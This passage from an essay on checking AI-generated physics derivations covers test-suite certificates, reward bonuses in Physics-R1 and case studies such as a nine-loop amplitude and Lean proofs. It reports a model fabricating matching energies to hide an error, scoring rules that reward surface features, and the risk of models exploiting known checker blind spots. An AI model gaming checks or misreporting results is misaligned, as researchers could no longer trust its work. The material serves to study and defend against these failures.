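If someone forgot the mesons, the second total would be 1.72 and the claim would fail. But deleting an interaction between the particles would leave the total at 1.52, because the total depends only on the particles' numbers and charges. The program therefore runs other tests. For example, it checks that the charges in every interaction term add up to 2 and that the two theories agree on a list of simple combinations of particles.

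Yu started with pairs of theories that pass every test and made one change to one theory in each pair. This produced 145 broken claims: 38 with a deleted interaction term, 13 with a reversed sign, 52 with altered charges and 42 with a different number of colours. Yu kept a broken claim only if the program rejected it, so the set cannot show how often the program misses one.

Language models then edited the broken theory until the program accepted the pair or they ran out of attempts. The table gives the share of claims they repaired, averaged over three runs.

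| How the model worked | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Up to five attempts, told only that the last one failed | 16.6% | 14.0% |
| Up to five attempts, told which tests failed | 14.7% | 22.8% |
| Up to eleven independent attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% |

Retrying with no detail about the failure raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Naming the failed tests added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but made no clear difference for DeepSeek-Chat. In separate trials on claims with two changes, DeepSeek-Chat never repaired more than 7% of the claims.

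Yu took two precautions against empty repairs. Every theory is equivalent to itself, so a model could pass all the matching tests by returning the original theory as its own partner. The program therefore rejects verbatim copies, although a copy with renamed particles would be just as trivial. The final test is also stricter for 111 of the 145 claims. The program compares combinations of up to three particles during the repair and up to five at the end, and the model never sees the result of the longer comparison in advance. For the other 34 claims both comparisons are the same, and the safeguards are the ban on copying and hiding the numbers behind each failure.

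A claim that passes gets a certificate, which means only that no test failed. On a typical claim, the program judges 11 of the 23 conditions and records the other 12 as unjudged. Passing all 23 would still not prove the claim, because two theories can agree on finitely many quantities and differ elsewhere. A failure does not always disprove a claim either, because the program usually sorts combinations by the number of particles in them, and one theory may describe with a single meson what its partner describes with two quarks. Yu therefore calls this comparison a proxy, not a physical requirement.

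The success rates count certificates, not proven equivalences, and a certificate is weaker evidence of a right answer when it follows many attempts. In an invented example, a model gets half of its problems right 90% of the time and the other half only 1% of the time, and a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. After a single attempt, 89% of the answers that pass are right. If the model can try up to eleven times and stops at the first pass, that share falls to 61%, because most of the additional passes are wrong answers to the hard problems. A verifier should therefore ask how many attempts came before the one that passed.

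### A bonus for recognizable units

Training can create the same pressure in a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained a small model on physics problems this way and compared two scoring rules. One gave 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. The other added small bonuses, including 0.15 points for what the paper's main text calls dimensional consistency.

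The program that awards this bonus does not compare units. It looks for numbers followed by a unit and pays if it finds at least one and recognizes them all. If each line below were a model's whole solution for the time t that a body takes to fall from height h, the bonus and a real check would disagree on two of the three:

| Solution | Bonus | Units match |
|---|---|---|
| t = 2 s | yes | yes |
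| t = 2 kg | yes | no |
| t = √(2h/g) | no | yes |

Yang works through a problem whose answer is 19.6 N. One attempt gives 42.0, and another gives 19.8, which is just outside the 1% tolerance. The attempt that gives 42.0 gets 0.10 points for boxing its answer, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.20 for a fraction that algebra software can read, a total of 0.45. The attempt that gives 19.8 has no such fraction and gets 0.25. Training compares each attempt with the average of its group, here 0.625, so it discourages the near miss about twice as strongly as the answer that is wrong by more than a factor of 2.

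Correct answers gain nothing from the bonuses because the program caps every score at 1. The bonuses therefore mainly rank wrong answers by appearance.

After equal training, the plain right-or-wrong rule did better by 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points on three of four sets of open-ended problems, and about the same on the fourth. Yang trained only once with each rule and did not remove the bonuses one at a time, so the effect of the unit bonus alone is unknown. A bonus given only when units match would be harder to get without doing any physics, but it would still reward a formula with a wrong dimensionless factor as much as the right one.

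### A model that misleads on purpose

None of these studies shows a model deliberately building a wrong derivation to deceive a checker. In the closest case, from Pozsgay and Vona, the model reported false energies only when the true ones would have exposed a mistake. This looks deliberate, but the model would have produced the same report if it had assumed agreement and filled in matching numbers.

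Zubeldia and colleagues list the exploitation of known weaknesses among the risks of using AI reviewers widely. A verifier usually cannot tell from a derivation whether an error is deliberate, but intent affects how far a measured detection rate applies. A checker that finds 90% of planted errors may find none of the errors from a misleading model, if that model can predict which errors the checker misses and use only those. The filter in *FLAWS* gives an idea of how many detectable errors a model could screen out by testing them against a known checker first.

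### Defences

The first defence is to withhold some of the checks, as described earlier. Yu's results give another reason to do this when the verifier gives feedback. Qwen-Plus passed more often when told which tests had failed, but the pass rate alone cannot show how many of the extra passes came from better physics.

The second is to ask for a reason for every numerical factor, and then to change the circumstance that the reason refers to. For the pressure of the gas, nmv², the factors are easy to miss because they multiply to 1:

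| Factor | Reason | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | each particle's momentum reverses at the wall | if the wall absorbs the particles, the factor becomes 1 |
| ½ | only half of the particles move towards the wall | if all of them do, the factor becomes 1 |

The derivation with two compensating mistakes has no 2 and no ½, so it would need to include a reason why both are missing. A number that someone tuned to fit, like the 0.27 in Nguyen's project, has no justification. A model can still invent a plausible reason, so the verifier should carry out the change in the last column as well as read the explanation.

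This would not have caught the error in Einstein's 1911 formula for the bending of light, because every factor followed from the premises, one of which was wrong. The verifier should therefore also list the equations a derivation assumes and compare each with a reference, as Skepthical does.

The third defence is to test the checker on planted errors before relying on it. The verifier takes a few correct derivations from the same field, has someone else plant errors in some of them, and gives the checker the whole set without saying which ones were changed. The errors should include wrong factors and wrong premises carried consistently through the derivation, because a checker that only compares units would score well if every planted error broke the units. Anything the checker flags in an unchanged derivation should be rechecked, since it may be a real mistake.

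The trial needs to use the same prompt and tools as the real work. With the shortest prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts, although it had a computer algebra system available, and found 19% of the mathematical errors. With the longest prompt and the same model and tools, it found 71%.

A checker can also do well in a small trial by luck. If it finds all 10 planted errors, it could still miss up to 26% of errors of that kind, at 95% confidence. If it finds all 30 in a larger trial, the upper limit is about 10%.

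## What a clean pass is worth and what to do next

The chance that a derivation that passes is wrong depends on the detection rate and on how often the model makes errors. As an illustration, suppose that 300 of 1,000 derivations are wrong, and that the three checks flag 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. The checks then flag 180 wrong derivations and 14 correct ones. Of the 806 that pass, 120 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of an error from 30% to about 15%.

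A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the checks may catch a smaller share of them. If 50 of the 1,000 derivations are wrong, and the checks flag a fifth of those and no correct ones, then 990 pass and 40 of them are wrong. A clean pass lowers the chance of an error only from 5% to about 4%, so most of the verifier's confidence in a derivation that passes comes from the model's record on similar problems.

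Both results follow from one rule:

odds of error after a pass = odds before × (share of wrong derivations that pass) / (share of correct ones that pass).

The odds are the number of wrong derivations for each correct one. In the first case they are 3/7 before the checks. Multiplying by 0.40/0.98 gives 0.175, which corresponds to a 14.9% chance that the derivation is wrong.

A verifier seldom knows the detection rate, so it helps to try more than one value. If the checks in the first case caught 30% of the wrong derivations instead of 60%, the chance of an error after a pass would be 23%.

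Whether a 4% chance of error is low enough depends on how much work will rest on the formula. If it is a month of work, say 160 hours, a 4% chance of losing it means an average loss of about six and a half hours, so a two-hour test that catches nine errors in ten is worth running. The test would not be worthwhile if the formula only feeds a plot that takes ten minutes to redo.

### Why more checks of the same kind add little

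Each further limit will tend to catch less than 60% of the remaining errors, because the errors that survive the first round are the ones that checks of this kind tend to miss. For example, the doubled law of gravity passes the test in which one mass goes to zero, and it also passes when both masses go to zero or the distance becomes very large.

The table continues the first example. It starts from the 806 derivations that passed, and every new test flags 2% of the correct ones.

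| Next test | Wrong ones left | Correct ones left | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same checks again | 120 | 686 | 14.9% |
| Similar checks, which catch 20% of the remaining errors | 96 | 672 | 12.5% |
| Independent checks, which catch 60% | 48 | 672 | 6.7% |
| A different kind of test, which catches 95% | 6 | 672 | 0.9% |

Two checks are independent here if an error missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. Exact independence is rare, but a verifier can get closer to it by asking which mistake would have passed every check so far, then choosing a test that would catch it.

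### When the constraints determine the answer

Limits and symmetries can prove a formula right if the answer must come from a limited family and only one member of the family passes. The rod from earlier is a small example. Its moment of inertia is a sum of masses times squared distances from the pivot. Each squared distance is a quadratic polynomial in the pivot's position a, so the sum must be one too. With x = a/L,

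I = mL²(A + Bx + Cx²),

and only the three numbers A, B and C are unknown.

1. Measuring from the other end replaces x with 1 − x and must not change I. This requires B = −C.
2. With the pivot at one end, I is mL²/3, so A = 1/3.
3. With the pivot very far away, on a long weightless arm, all the mass is at a distance of about a. Then I must approach ma², so C = 1.

The result is mL²(1/3 − x + x²), and no other quadratic passes. The model's faulty formula had C = 2/3, so it passed the first two tests and would have failed the third.

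The proof depends on knowing that the answer is a quadratic. Otherwise one could add any multiple of x(1 − x)e^(−(x − ½)²) and still meet the constraints, because this term is symmetric, vanishes at both ends and tends to zero for a distant pivot. The constraints also have to be right, and an extra one helps to test them. If someone had taken the distant limit to be 2ma², C would be 2 and a rod pivoted at its centre would have a moment of inertia of −mL²/6, which is impossible because masses and squared distances are never negative.

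### The nine-loop amplitude

In 2026, Claude applied the same idea on a much larger scale to a six-particle scattering amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists approach an exact amplitude through corrections called loops, and most calculations stop after two or three. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that the physicist Lance Dixon's team took this amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

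In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in the field, challenged AI companies to reach nine loops with the computing power of an ordinary academic. Meeting the challenge took only a month, as he describes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). Two physicists at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a one-sentence statement of the problem and then asked for little more than progress reports.

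Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and others had developed. It begins with a long list of functions that could appear in the answer, each multiplied by an unknown number. Symmetries and physical requirements then give equations for those numbers, as they did for A, B and C. For example, when the momenta of two particles become parallel, the amplitude has to reduce to an amplitude for fewer particles.

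ITHome describes how Claude reduced the list. It first calculated a form factor, a simpler related quantity. At nine loops, the established procedure would have left 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the equations to fit in the computer's memory. Claude guessed part of the answer from antipodal duality, a relation between the form factor and the amplitude. This guess, together with symmetry, cut the unknowns to 76,000. Further physical conditions then eliminated candidates until one solution remained. Claude used whole numbers throughout to avoid rounding errors, and the arithmetic can be repeated with different large primes as a check.

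Claude then used the duality to convert the form factor into the amplitude. On a single slice through the space of possible momenta, the result has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

The guess is the obvious weak point, because the duality might have failed at nine loops. But Claude also calculated the amplitude a second way, by applying the bootstrap to it directly. 张 reports that the two results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. A failure of the duality or an error in either program would almost certainly have made them differ. However, if both calculations made the same wrong assumption about the kind of function to expect, comparing them could not reveal it.

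Dixon received the result on September 1 and confirmed it after two weeks of checking. ITHome does not say which tests Dixon ran, but reports Dixon's view that one wrong sign can ruin a whole calculation of this type. This makes sense if there are more equations than unknowns, since one faulty equation then usually leaves no solution. Dixon also regarded the agreement as a check on the team's earlier results, which Claude had relied on. A group in Beijing led by Song He posted the central part of the same amplitude on September 17. GPT-6 worked out some of their constraints, while the researchers designed the overall calculation.

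Von Hippel wrote about the result without having seen Claude's logs. The logs matter less for judging whether the amplitude is right than they would for an ordinary derivation, because the constraints apply to the finished coefficients however Claude found them.

### Why most derivations have no such list

In *It Got to My Field*, a follow-up on his blog 4gravitons, von Hippel calls the problem "particularly easy to verify" and says it came with a clear recipe, refined over several papers. The recipe includes the list of functions, which physicists could trust because it had worked at successive loop orders.

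A typical derivation gives no comparable reason to limit the answer to a known list of functions. Before Planck, no one knew what kind of function described thermal radiation. Even when the answer is probably an exponential or a ratio of polynomials, the correct formula could contain a term outside that family. A verifier who wants to use this kind of argument therefore needs a reason why the answer must belong to the list, such as the squared distances in the case of the rod.

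Checking units sometimes leaves only a few possible formulas. For long waves on deep water, it leaves ω² = Cgk, where only the number C is unknown, and one careful measurement of a wave is enough to determine C.

### Tests that cost more

If there is no list, the next step is a different kind of test from the quick checks. The table lists the tests roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest, although a second method and a second model often take about the same amount of work.

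| Test | What it adds | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical evaluation | finds wrong factors and errors between the limits | a wrong starting equation that the program also uses |
| Second method | finds missing terms and faults in the first method | a premise that both methods share |
| Second model | finds slips and guesses peculiar to one model | a familiar mistake that both models make |
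| Formal proof | finds gaps in the logic, including rare exceptions | a wrong definition or physical premise |

### Numerical evaluation

A numerical test can catch only errors made after the point where the program starts. In the lifetime problem described earlier, o3 wrote 32π instead of 8π because its amplitude lacked a factor of 2. A program that integrated o3's amplitude numerically would reproduce 32π, while one that built the amplitude from the interaction might find the missing factor. For the same reason, integrating Einstein's 1911 equations numerically would not have exposed the error in his prediction for the bending of starlight.

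Testing at sample points also can't rule out errors at other points. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* mentions this limitation in describing quantum circuits that Claude Mythos 5 designed. One circuit performs a step in quantum algorithms for breaking elliptic-curve encryption. Claude found a formula that recovers certain information from the numbers in the calculation, so the circuit doesn't have to store it. Claude tested the formula in large numerical simulations and also formalized the claim in Lean, where a proof can cover every input.

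### A second method

In another 2026 calculation, the physical conclusion depended on a single sign. *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр*, a Russian news report, describes an internal Anthropic model's work on a question that physicists posed in 2003. The question concerns the same N=4 theory, now on the surface of a four-dimensional ball. When heated, the theory passes from a confined phase, in which particles such as gluons cannot move independently, to a deconfined phase, in which they can. Physicists already knew that this change is abrupt, like boiling, at strong coupling, but they did not know whether it is also abrupt at weak coupling.

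A quantity u, the size of the Polyakov loop, is zero in the confined phase and positive in the deconfined one. Near the transition, the system seeks the lowest value of roughly

S = au² + bu⁴,

where a falls through zero as the temperature rises. What happens depends on b:

- If b is positive, the lowest point stays at u = 0 until a becomes negative. It then moves to u² = −a/(2b), which grows smoothly from zero, so the transition is continuous.
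- If b is negative, S starts to fall at large u while a is still positive. The system can jump from u = 0 to a large value, so the transition is abrupt.

Claude found b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures the strength of the coupling. The transition is therefore abrupt at weak coupling too.

The dimensional, limiting-case and symmetry checks would not have detected a wrong sign in b. Both u and λ are pure numbers, so there are no units to check. As λ goes to zero, b vanishes whichever sign it has, and the u⁴ term has the same symmetry either way. One can also compare the result with gravity, because N=4 theory has an equivalent description in terms of black holes. With b negative, S has two minima with a maximum between them, which gives three states: confined, deconfined and an unstable one between them. These match a hot gas, a large black hole and a small unstable black hole in the gravitational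 description. The match supports the negative sign but cannot prove it, since the gravitational picture applies at strong coupling and Claude's calculation applies at weak coupling.

The calculation therefore needed stronger tests. Several copies of Claude worked on separate parts under a coordinating model. They used independent programs and methods, compared the output with exact solutions and published calculations, and reproduced known results for parts of the theory. The physicist who set the task also checked the result against known special cases.

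One group of coefficients came from a single method, but the researchers estimated that an error there could not be large enough to reverse the sign of b. An estimate like this is useful whenever a second method covers only part of a derivation. If the untested part is small compared with the total, an error in it could change the last digits of 1.481 but would not reverse the sign.

The researchers also point out that they have not shown the transition to be abrupt at every coupling in between.

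A second method is most useful if it could fail for a different reason than the first. The verifier can list each method's assumptions and note which ones they share, because agreement between the methods doesn't test those.

### A second model

A second model can derive the result again with about as much work as the first attempt took. If the two answers differ, either at least one is wrong or the models used different conventions. If they agree, they may still have made the same mistake, as happened when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in Schwartz's project.

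Suppose two models are each wrong 4% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 0.16% of cases, and they would rarely give the same wrong answer. Now suppose half of each model's errors are mistakes the other model also makes, such as applying a familiar textbook formula where it doesn't hold. The two models then agree on a wrong answer in 2% of cases and on the right one in about 94%. When they agree, the chance of an error is 2/96, or about 2%, which is only half the 4% for one model alone. These figures are also illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap for physics derivations.

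The overlap is probably larger between related models. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) says that an extended version of GPT-5.2 both derived GPT-5.2 Pro's gluon formula independently and proved it. The two systems share much of their training, so they could share a misconception. The physicists' check by hand did not depend on either model's judgement.

To reduce the overlap, the second model should come from a different developer and receive only the problem, with the conventions written out. If it sees the first derivation, it may follow the same route or accept a premise because it looks plausible. Asking it to use a different method is better still, because this combines two tests with little extra work.

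The verifier should also compare intermediate results as well as the final formula. If two models reach the same answer with different values for an intermediate quantity, they have either used different definitions or made mistakes that cancel out.

### Formal proof

A formal proof, which Lean checks line by line, usually takes more work than any other test because someone has to state everything precisely and fill in details that a physicist would skip. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that AI agents are quickly reducing this work, though they are still better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions.

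Formalization exposed an error in a 2006 physics paper that many later papers had cited. The paper concerned a theory with two Higgs fields, where the Standard Model has one, and gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee stability, meaning that the theory's potential energy cannot fall without limit. When Joseph Tooby-Smith tried to formalize the result in Lean, the proof failed because the condition is not sufficient in a marginal case. Фокус's *Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки* recounts that Tooby-Smith had not set out to find mistakes, and that this was the first physics paper he had examined in this way. The original authors agreed with the finding and planned a correction. Tooby-Smith thinks the error is unlikely to cause problems in the papers that relied on the result.

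An invented potential shows how a condition like this can look sufficient and still fail:

V = t⁴r² − tr.

Here r is the size of the fields, which is never negative, and t sets their direction. For any positive t, the r² term wins when r is large, so V cannot fall forever. If t is zero, V is zero, and if t is negative, V is never negative. A verifier who sends r to infinity in one direction after another will find nothing wrong. But for positive t, the lowest value of V is −1/(4t²):

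| t | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −25 |
| 0.01 | −2,500 |

As t approaches zero, the potential's lowest value falls without bound, so the potential is unstable. Taking limits at a fixed t does not show this. An attempt to prove stability formally would fail because it requires a single lower bound that holds for every t, and none exists.

A successful Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. Krippendorf and colleagues separate this from the questions of whether that statement expresses the intended physics and whether its assumptions suit the system under study.

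In one short example, a particle has a positive mass m and a velocity v, and Lean proves that its kinetic energy ½mv² is never negative. Lean would accept the same theorem if someone had defined the kinetic energy as mv², which is never negative either. The example also represents mass and velocity as ordinary real numbers, so Lean would let a user add them together, a mistake that a simple unit check catches. It still makes sense to run the quick checks on a formula before formalizing it, and to check the formal definitions in the same way.

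### Judging the premises

Most of theoretical physics has no rigorous proofs to formalize. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, shows what Lean can do in such a case, using the Seiberg–Witten solution as the example. This solution uses the geometry of a family of curves to describe exactly how a relative of the strong-force theory behaves at low energies. Physicists trust it partly because a different calculation by Nikita Nekrasov confirmed it. Proving it from first principles would require a rigorous construction of the quantum theory, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem.

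Douglas instead wrote the physical input as eight named hypotheses, H0 to H7. One states that the low-energy description breaks down only where a charged particle becomes massless. Others specify a symmetry and the behaviour at weak coupling. For the simplest version of the theory, Lean checks that the solution follows from these hypotheses and some classical mathematics. The results for more general versions still depend on mathematical statements that Douglas assumes without a formal proof.

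Lean helps with a mistake that Douglas considers typical of AI derivations, in which the model invents an assumption and presents it as derived. Any such assumption has to appear either in the theorem's statement or in a list of axioms that Lean prints on request, so the verifier can read a short list instead of the whole proof.

The list of hypotheses must be read carefully. The one about weak coupling needed an extra clause on how certain coefficients scale, because without it the hypothesis would have excluded nothing. Hypotheses can also contradict one another, and then Lean can prove any statement from them, true or false. One safeguard is to give an example that satisfies them all. Douglas also had outside reviewers examine the hypotheses, and he compared them with an independent numerical calculation.

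People, and sometimes experiments, therefore still have to test the physical premises of a formal proof. Einstein's 1911 formula for the bending of starlight could be proved as a theorem in Lean, but someone would first have to write down its hidden premise about the geometry of space. Lean could not show that this premise is false, though a physicist reading the theorem's premises could see that the result depended on it.
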